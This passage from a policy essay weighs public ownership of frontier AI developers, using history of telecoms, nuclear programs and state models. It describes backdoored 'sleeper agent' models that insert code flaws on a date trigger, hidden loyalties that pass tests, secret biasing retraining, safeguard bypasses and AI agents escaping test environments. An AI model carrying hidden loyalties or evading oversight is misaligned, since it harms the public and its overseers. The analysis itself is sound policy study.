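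Private carriers in rich democracies have also yielded to government demands. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some communications without the usual court warrants, and AT&T helped. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that equipment in a San Francisco building was copying internet traffic and sending it to a secret room. In 2015 the *New York Times* and ProPublica published NSA documents that described AT&T's "extreme willingness to help". Customers had sued, but in 2008 Congress gave immunity to the companies that had helped.

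Qwest, a smaller carrier, turned down an NSA request for customers' call records because the agency had no court order, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Private ownership meant that several companies could each refuse, and at least one did. That provided some protection, though not for AT&T's customers.

Everyone notices an internet shutdown within minutes, but the AT&T wiretaps ran for years before the public heard of them. Secretly changing a model would be more like the wiretaps, because users see only the model's answers and can't easily tell a slight bias from an ordinary mistake.

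### How a model could help a few people seize power

The worst kind of misuse would be a seizure of power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and gave up after three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation, even in an established democracy.

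AI would make state misuse easier mainly by replacing people who might expose it. To use invented numbers, if an illegal plan needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, someone almost certainly will. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 30 people, the chance of exposure falls to 26%. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people with access to the weights from 1,000 to 30 made theft much less likely, but the same cut makes it much easier for the remaining 30 to abuse the model.

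Exclusive access would add to this. Competing companies have to sell their best models fairly soon, so their customers, rivals and critics all get comparable models. A single state project could keep its best model to itself for a year. The leaders with access could use it to plan, break into computers or write propaganda, while everyone who might resist them had only weaker models.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest of these dangers to detect. A few people could train a model to serve them secretly while it behaved normally in tests. If the army, the tax office and the courts all used that model, the same hidden loyalty would be present in all three. It could also pass to later models, since AI now does much of the work of building its successors. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a crude version is possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt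 gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A flexible loyalty to a person is much harder to plant than a reaction to a date, but it would probably be harder to find too.

Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, weighs these dangers in its analysis of whether the West should have a single AGI project. It thinks merging the projects would probably be harmful on balance, because of the risks from concentrated power. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill to expose wrongdoing, and it would work more closely with the government. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and says its answer could change if the danger from misaligned AI were large enough. It puts that danger below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates.

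Whether merging AI projects into one is worthwhile can depend on how large the risk of losing control of AI is to begin with. Suppose merging would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a seizure of power from 3% to 6%, and suppose both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, merging lowers it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of a seizure of power. If it starts at 30%, merging lowers it by six points and is clearly worthwhile. Forethought doubts that merging would significantly reduce the risk of losing control, in which case the size of that risk hardly matters.

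Forethought's verdict concerns the number of projects rather than their ownership. A private company would create the monopoly Forethought fears if it bought all its rivals, but a state that owned one laboratory among several would not. The Sanders bill would keep the companies separate, but they would be less independent because one commission would hold half the votes in each.

Supporters of public ownership have two good replies: company leaders could do the same things, and private owners have also had trouble with political tampering. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup, and these leaders know their models better than any minister does. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change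 to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy, but a careful retraining would have been harder to spot. Still, a company's leader would have to win over or defeat the army, the police and the courts. A president already commands the army and has considerable influence over federal police, and many people obey a president's orders by default.

The other reply is that a legislature can bind a public body by law. Forethought suggests, for example, limiting a central project to pre-training and safety tests while private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. These ideas are sensible, but Forethought points out that they would be easier to abandon than competition, because the project could survive without them. It had seen no plan that it thought was nearly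 strong enough. Legal limits protect the public only if somebody is able to keep refusing illegal orders.

### A president orders a retrained model

Suppose that three months before an election, a president wants to secretly change the country's most widely used model so that it praises the government's record and is vague about the government's opponents. A small team with access to the weights could fine-tune the model to do this, probably without much time.

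Under full state ownership, the order would go to the laboratory's director. A director who refused could be fired the same day, since presidents can generally dismiss the heads of executive agencies. Congress has protected some officials by letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing".

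The engineers could refuse too, and civil service law would give them some protection. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect that law as well. Federal employees normally appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Supreme Court had already let Trump dismiss board members.

The binding expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could still help, since the Congressional Research Service thinks Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. The safeguard would be stronger if a fixed number of board members had to approve every change to a public model, because firing the dissenters would not supply the missing votes. If the board could only veto changes, firing its members would prevent the veto.

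The Constitution would offer less protection than Sanders's argument implies. Courts generally let the government choose its own message, and they might treat a state model's answers as government speech. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorized propaganda, though its auditor, the GAO, can report a violation but not stop it.

Under half ownership, more people could obstruct the president. The U.S. Senate bill would let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill eleven days before the Supreme Court rejected a similar limit for the trade commission. The new commission might still keep its protection. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and a lawyer could argue that casting shareholder votes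 is different. But that argument is unreliable, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power and the commission would sit inside the Treasury.

If the president could replace the commissioners, the new ones would have to come from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. This would be a serious obstacle only when the opposition controls at least one chamber. Even a commission wholly loyal to the president would need some private directors to support a formal proposal, but the American Action Forum warns that fear of government retribution could change how those directors vote. A phone call from the White House to the chief executive would also not appear in the commission's published votes.

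Under regulated private ownership, the president would have no general power to order the retraining. The company could refuse and go to court, where it would have a fairly strong case. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech, but a secret order to favor one side in an election would be a bad case for the government to test that question with. Engineers who resigned could work for a competitor, and the public could compare the model's answers with those of competing models.

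The government would still have plenty of influence. It could withhold contracts, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, or offer new ones. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers. A chief executive who wanted a favor might also do what the president asked without being threatened, as AT&T did for the NSA.

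Strict safety regulation would increase this influence, because a regulator that can stop a model's release can also threaten to do so for political reasons. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss a regulator who refused to make the threat. Congress could limit the danger by listing the only grounds for blocking a release and giving companies a quick appeal to judges, whom the president can't dismiss.

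More people could refuse the order under private ownership than under a half share, and far more than under full state ownership. This ranking assumes that several companies compete and that the government obeys the courts. It also depends on American law. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. But in a country whose constitution lets the legislature protect officials from dismissal, such protection could make it much safer for the people running a state laboratory to refuse.

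## Could a public owner stay at the frontier, and would falling behind matter?

Even if the people running a state laboratory could safely refuse improper orders, the laboratory would still have to keep up with private and foreign rivals. The sixth premise of the case for public ownership is that it could, and most opponents of nationalization think this is false. They may be right that state ownership slows innovation. But slower innovation might also leave more time for testing, so it isn't obvious that the public would be less safe.

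### When states sold their telephone companies

In the 1980s and 1990s many governments sold their national telephone companies, which let economists study the effects of a change of owner. *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 2001) followed 30 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1984 to 1997. It compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, and controls for income, population and general trends. The estimates below come from a working-paper version, *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999). A separate regulator here means one outside a ministry's direct control.

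| Change | Telephone lines per 100 people | Payphones per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Privatization without a separate regulator | −1.45 | −220 |
| Privatization with a separate regulator | −0.2 | +650 |
| Each additional mobile competitor | +0.25 | +98 |

The average was 4.45 lines per 100 people, so a fall of 1.45 is about a third of the average. Selling an unregulated monopoly seems to have made service worse. But Wallsten warns that governments may have been more likely to sell when service was already poor. The study also counts the sale of even a small stake as privatization.

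Other studies found benefits from privatization. Ros (2000) estimated that it cut the unmet demand for telephones in Latin America by about 28%, after accounting for changes in how companies set their charges. In *The Impact of Privatization and Competition in the Telecommunications Sector Around the World*, Li and Xu (2004) found that full privatization raised productivity and expanded networks, but that partial sales had no significant effect when the state kept control. Competition also helped. The result on partial sales is a mild warning for the Sanders bill, since a company half owned by the state might behave more like a state company than its private shareholders expect.

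Competition and regulation mattered as well as ownership, and in Wallsten's data they mattered more. This suggests that a state could buy one AI developer without slowing it much if the others kept competing with it, but that merging them all would be riskier. This is a problem for anyone who wants public ownership to end racing, because the competition that would keep a public laboratory at the frontier also gives developers a reason to skip tests.

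The R Street Institute argues that nationalizing AI would replace experiments by many companies with decisions by officials, and that innovation would stagnate. One of its main examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares until Congress dismantled it. But the airlines were private, so this is an argument against rules that keep out competitors. Most of the companies in the telephone studies were installing equipment that others had invented, so the studies are better evidence about running a network than about running a research laboratory.

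### The year the Post Office ran the telephones

The US government took over the country's whole telephone system during the First World War. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how Congress gave President Woodrow Wilson the power to do this as an emergency measure. Wilson had indicated that he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on July 16, 1918, and ordered the takeover six days later, although there had been no strike.

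The government took control but did not buy the companies. A memo from the time, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued the property of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and predicted that the public's main objection to keeping the networks would be the cost of buying them. The government instead guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and bore any losses.

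Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, was in charge but had nobody who knew how to run a telephone network. He told all the companies' managers and workers to stay in their jobs, and by January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives was running the system. An AT&T vice president later told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

Supporters of public ownership had expected lower prices, since the Post Office did not need to make a profit. Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, later reduced to $3.50, and raised long-distance rates by 20%. These increases and higher local rates came to roughly $50 million. The system still lost money, and the Treasury had to pay the companies just over $13 million.

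Public management does not deserve all the blame for this. AT&T's wages had risen by about half during the war, and the price of copper had doubled at one point. The company's own executives said they would have sought higher rates too. People also complained that service had got worse, which executives and postal officials both blamed on wartime shortages and the loss of workers to the army.

By the spring of 1919 almost nobody wanted government control of the telephone networks to continue. Customers resented the rates, state regulators had lost their power over local prices, and telephone workers in New England had gone on strike. The companies lobbied to get their networks back, and the government returned them on July 31, 1919, a year after taking them. During that year Burleson, who believed in a single national system, had approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies.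 The mergers helped AT&T regain its monopoly, so the effect on competition outlasted state control.

Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Still, one year of state control under the same managers can't show much about its effect on innovation. Their evidence from Europe is more relevant. State agencies that had invested heavily in the telegraph tried to protect it from the telephone, even when they owned both. A government that had just spent billions on one kind of AI model might be similarly slow to support a method that made it obsolete.

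### State laboratories with private managers

The Manhattan Project shows that a state can own work at the frontier of science. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. But outside organizations did most of the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, so those laboratories can set pay and hire people outside the civil service rules.

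The government also created competition between its own laboratories. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to push Los Alamos to work faster. Within a few years, Livermore was designing a warhead small enough for submarine missiles. So a state can own every laboratory and still have competition, though two public AI laboratories competing for the same budget might take shortcuts to impress Congress.

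The Manhattan Project had some advantages that an AI project would probably lack. It had first claim on scarce materials and spent about $2 billion with few questions from Congress. No private company was building a bomb, so its scientists couldn't leave for a better-paid job at a competitor.

### People, chips and time

Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay at a nationalized laboratory into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Fewer rivals might be able to outbid the state under their proposal, because it would nationalize companies only after those companies had failed financially. But Google could still pay its researchers from its advertising profits, and foreign companies could also make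 offers.

The government could afford to pay researchers much more. Hiring 1,000 leading researchers at an average of $2 million a year would cost $2 billion a year, which is small compared with the cost of chips. The obstacle is political, because they would earn, on average, five times the president's salary. A contractor could pay such salaries more easily than a federal agency could, which is a good reason to model the public owner on the national laboratories instead of the Post Office.

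Computing is a bigger expense. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about twice the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages for the entire government. A public laboratory would need only a fraction of what the companies spent, because much of their capacity serves customers. But it would probably still need tens of billions of dollars every year, and Congress usually approves budgets one year at a time, often late. Janson and Yoo add that a state enterprise can't sell shares to investors willing to take big risks, so it has to rely on taxes, debt or its own revenue.

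The government also buys computers slowly. The Department of Energy announced the contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore for nuclear weapons research, in 2019, and the machine entered full service around the start of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data center, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days in 2024. The comparison favors xAI because it bought chips already in production, while Livermore ordered a machine based on future ones. The government can move faster when companies share the cost. In October 2025 the department announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for an AI machine at Oak Ridge that was due within about six months.

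Speed matters because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, an expensive model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. They use this to argue that private developers may never recover their costs, but the loss of value would hurt a public developer just as much. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed models on the market, so if purchasing rules delayed a public laboratory by a year, it would be guarding models weaker than those anyone could download.

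### Apertus and other public models

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the best-documented large model built with public money. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* lists Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, as a strategic partner. The developers released the first version in September 2025 under a license that lets almost anyone use and change it, so legal ownership matters very little.

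The larger version has 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in both the European Union's AI Act and the Sanders bill.

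Their results also compare Apertus with two open-weight models of similar size from private companies, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Both came out in late 2024 and were behind the frontier by the time Apertus appeared.

| Test, in percent | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
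| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Harmful behavior (HarmBench, lower is better) | 31.9 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

Apertus was therefore well behind a private model of about the same size from a year earlier. Some of the gap reflects its developers' priorities. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and used about 40% of the training data for languages other than English. They also hadn't yet used the reinforcement learning that improved most rivals' mathematics and programming. Apertus did better than Llama 3.3 at translating Romansh, a small Swiss language that few companies would support. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Version 1.5, from 2026, added reasoning and support for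 more than text.

The developers of Apertus have been much more open about safety than most companies are. They published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, along with its poor results. They tested by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing that they thought justified delaying the release. They chose not to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, because anyone with the weights could remove that resistance. Instead, they filtered the training data and left other protections to whoever runs the model. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus still reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

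Publishing the weights was a reasonable choice for a model this far behind, because stronger ones were already available to download, but it would be a bad precedent for a public owner of a frontier model. Publishing also meant that the developers saw little of how people used Apertus. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the researchers first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its AI assistant. A company that hosts its own model can collect such feedback from the first day.

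Other state-backed projects have followed a similar path. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which was briefly among the best open-weight models. Its later models were much smaller. A Saudi government agency began the ALLaM series, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested a version with 7 billion weights. It scored slightly higher than the small Apertus model on general knowledge (62.9% against 60.9%) and far better on HarmBench, where lower is better (7.0% against 35.2%). Singapore's national program has built some of its models by further training open-weight models from companies such as Google. This is cheap but depends on those companies continuing to release them.

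None of these projects had a budget close to a frontier lab's, whereas a nationalized OpenAI would start at the frontier with experienced staff and many chips. Apertus shows that modest public funding can produce a useful and very transparent model, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a nationalized company would fall behind.

### Would slower be safer?

The reason for a delay matters as much as its length. If a public laboratory releases a model four months late because it was testing it, it may find dangerous behavior it would otherwise have missed, but waiting four months for chips adds no testing. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a public owner could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. Slowing down deliberately in this way could make a real difference if every leading developer did it.

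Public ownership would make less difference if it covered only one of several developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally advanced developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year.

| What the state does | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Leaves all three alone | 5.9% |
| Takes over one, and extra testing halves its risk | 4.9% |
| Takes over one, which falls too far behind to be dangerous | 4.0% |
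| Slows all three, and extra testing halves each one's risk | 3.0% |

In this example, the public laboratory reduces the total risk more by failing than by testing carefully. But closing it would have had the same effect, and the result assumes that nothing changes at the other two companies. If researchers who left the public laboratory took their methods to those companies, and this raised each one's risk to 2.5%, the total would be 4.9% again. The companies' risk could also fall, since the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts more caution when fewer teams compete.

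A public laboratory could do more for safety if it stayed in the lead. A developer four months ahead can test a model for three months and still release it first. A developer four months behind would fall seven months behind if it did the same testing, and its rivals would have no reason to wait. So even an owner who wants to go slowly has a reason to stay near the frontier, although trying to build a lead for this purpose could make the race worse.

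Slowing down may also make the next step more dangerous. If a laboratory pauses training for a year while chips and methods keep improving, its next model may be a much bigger jump than usual, with more new behavior to test at once. This is a reason to spend the pause on safety research and then resume in small steps, but it doesn't show that pausing is a mistake.

Falling behind would hurt safety research too. The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 were running on the leading companies' internal models. Researchers who had only a much weaker public model might never see such behavior or learn how to prevent it. They would have to ask private companies for access to stronger models, as outsiders do now.

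Older models are still useful for some questions, particularly when researchers know exactly what went into them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books into Apertus's training data between one and 128 times, then checked whether the model would reproduce them. To keep it from memorizing text, they had trained it with a method that skips some words of each passage. The model still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages nearly word for word. All 22 were from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appeared elsewhere in the data in slightly different formats that defeated the method. Outsiders could not run this experiment on a closed commercial model, because they can't control its training data. A weak model is enough for studying memorization, but studying how a highly capable agent might deceive its overseers requires a model capable enough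 to do it.

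## How other countries would respond

The last of the seven premises is that other countries would not react to a takeover in ways that cancel its safety gains at home. No country has nationalized a frontier developer, so the evidence is indirect. The best of it comes from the early years of atomic energy and from June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two American models.

A takeover could change the risk abroad in at least five ways. A rival government might see it as the start of a weapons program, and speed up its own developers' work or merge them. Allies who lost access, or feared losing it, might build their own models, which would mean more racing and more places to steal weights from. Researchers and companies might move and take their know-how with them. Other governments might copy the precedent, including some that no court or parliament restrains. A takeover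 could also reduce risk, because governments that hold the models themselves may find it easier to agree on limits and carry them out.

### The plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government expected other countries to learn how to make them. Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, led a committee on how to control the technology. It relied on a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, contributed many of the panel's ideas. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared in March.

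The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors of nationally owned plants would have to guess what the owners intended. The advisers proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made fissile material. With a license, countries could still carry out activities the advisers considered safe, such as medical uses and research with small reactors. Inspectors would not have to judge motives, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lasting lead.

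Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it needed Soviet consent.

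The order of the steps was an obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. If the order had been reversed, the Americans would have given up their advantage in return for a promise from a very secretive state. The Soviets also expected to be outvoted in any body without a veto. But better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb program in August 1945 and probably would not have given it up. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

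Part of the mechanism could work for AI because frontier training needs very large data centers, which are hard to hide. Governments could allow only an international body to train models above a certain size. But data centers also do ordinary computing, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were working on. And once people have downloaded a model, an authority can't take ownership of every copy.

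### Britain's bomb

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act). The Act gave the AEC its monopoly on fissile material and ended almost all sharing of atomic information with other countries. In January 1947 a small, secret committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952.

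Britain was already working toward its own bomb before the Act passed. It had set up an atomic research center in 1945, and that December ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. They feared the Soviet Union and could not be sure that the United States would defend Europe, since NATO did not exist until 1949. They also wanted Britain to remain a great power. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that no successor should have to put up with being talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. The Act removed the main alternative, a joint program, and made a British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but Britain would probably have built one even without the Act.

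The separate program was also dangerous. Britain made its plutonium in two air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. By 1957 their operators were under pressure to produce material for a hydrogen bomb, partly because the government hoped that a successful test would persuade Washington to cooperate again. That October one reactor caught fire and released radioactive iodine, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The British also knew too little about how energy builds up in a reactor's graphite, which the Americans had more experience with. A country that has to repeat an ally's work in a hurry is likely to have some accidents the ally could have helped it avoid, though it would be too much to say that the McMahon Act caused the fire.

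The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington. An ally could conclude that it can regain access to a technology by building its own. But West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons and chose to rely on American protection. A takeover of frontier AI would therefore probably provoke less duplication if it came with a guarantee of access that allies believed.

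### The American order of June 2026

The events of June 2026 gave allies a reason to doubt such a guarantee. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. To ensure compliance, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

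The US government lifted the order on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for these and future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

European politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Other lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body,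 described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a significant step toward making such cut-offs normal.

The practical harm was small. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, points out that most European businesses could use other models that were nearly as good. Shamir also thinks the government may have wanted to stop Americans from using Fable too, and used export law because it was available. That would make the order more a clumsy safety measure than an attack on allies, though foreigners could not tell which it was.

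Longer delays could do more damage. The EU got an earlier version of Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with American organizations to help them find software flaws. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes another delay of about three months, which ended in September. During such delays, American companies can repair flaws that European hospitals and power grids may still have. A state laboratory that kept its best model for its own country could make that country's networks safer while leaving its allies' exposed.

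Europe has begun to spend money on independence, but much less than frontier developers spend. Some of its plans came before the cut-off, as with Britain's reactor. The Commission published a package of proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI on June 3, nine days before the order (SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026)). European countries have since agreed to set up a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, which should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Anthropic agreed in May to pay xAI roughly that much every month to rent computing capacity. So a takeover by Washington is unlikely to create several new frontier developers in Europe within a year or two.

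Allies are more likely to switch to models that already exist. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that interventions like the June order make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because Washington can't cut off access to them. An American takeover meant to secure dangerous models could therefore send foreign users to models whose weights anyone can download.

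### Could the companies and researchers leave?

Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Moving the company would be very difficult because, although its owners could register a company in Vienna, the US government could treat sending the weights there as an export and forbid it. Shamir suggests that Europe build data centers that American companies need, which would make cut-offs more expensive for those companies. One reader answered that the June order applied to the company itself, so it would have reached servers in Europe too. That seems right, though a government may hesitate to use a power that costs its own companies a lot of money.

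Researchers can leave much more easily. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The June order cut off foreign employees' access to their own company's models for less than three weeks, but a state laboratory that required security clearances would permanently deny access to many of them.

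The United States has lost an important scientist this way before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over suspected communist ties. Five years later it let him go to China, where he went on to lead the missile program. One case proves little, and most researchers would probably move to another American company if they could. But if all the leading developers merged, there might be no other American company at the frontier.

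### Would China speed up?

People who study a merged American project make opposite predictions about China. The optimists argue that if the government pooled the leading companies' chips, the project might extend the American lead, and it would then have time to pause for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Aschenbrenner makes an argument of this kind and adds that better security would stop China from closing the gap by theft.

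Forethought takes this argument seriously but expects that centralizing would probably intensify the race. China might merge its developers in response, and might do so faster than the US. It might also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it for six months, however large the lead.

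In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centers. They argue that a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence would be too big to hide and would invite sabotage. They think this threat could be stabilizing, because it gives governments a reason not to rush for dominance. But this depends on each side judging correctly what the other is doing. China might attack if it mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence.

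In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. The case rests on the belief that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. But if it would, rivals have an overwhelming reason to prevent anyone from getting it, even at the risk of war. A system that powerful would also be very hard for its makers to control, and could destroy the democracy that built it. They describe the situation as a trust problem, in which both countries would prefer to hold back if each could be confident that the other would. On that view, ways of checking what the other country is doing matter more than a lead.

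Hostility could also cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. In the racing example of Armstrong and colleagues, reducing the number of teams from five to two cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to zero if enmity stays at half its maximum. But if an American takeover left one team each in the United States and China and raised their enmity to the maximum, the risk would be 50%. So a merger should not be assumed to reduce racing until someone has considered how the Chinese government would see it.

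Beijing may already believe that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of AI. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw proof of this in the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and in the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA. If so, Beijing would learn little from formal public ownership and might react less strongly than Forethought fears. It would react more strongly if the takeover came with military leadership or talk of permanent American dominance.

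American limits on chip sales make it hard for China to speed up training quickly, but stealing a model or damaging a data center takes far fewer chips. China might therefore respond to a takeover with more theft and sabotage than extra research, which is a reason to improve security before announcing a merger.

### What Beijing already controls

The Chinese state has not nationalized its leading AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba has public shareholders. The state holds small "special management" shares, which carry board seats, in some subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, and local government funds have invested in Z.AI. But shares are a minor part of its influence. The Cairo Review lists other means of influence, such as compulsory registration of models, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, Communist Party channels, and the allocation of computing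 power. It calls this "state steering" and argues that outright seizure could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make the companies useful.

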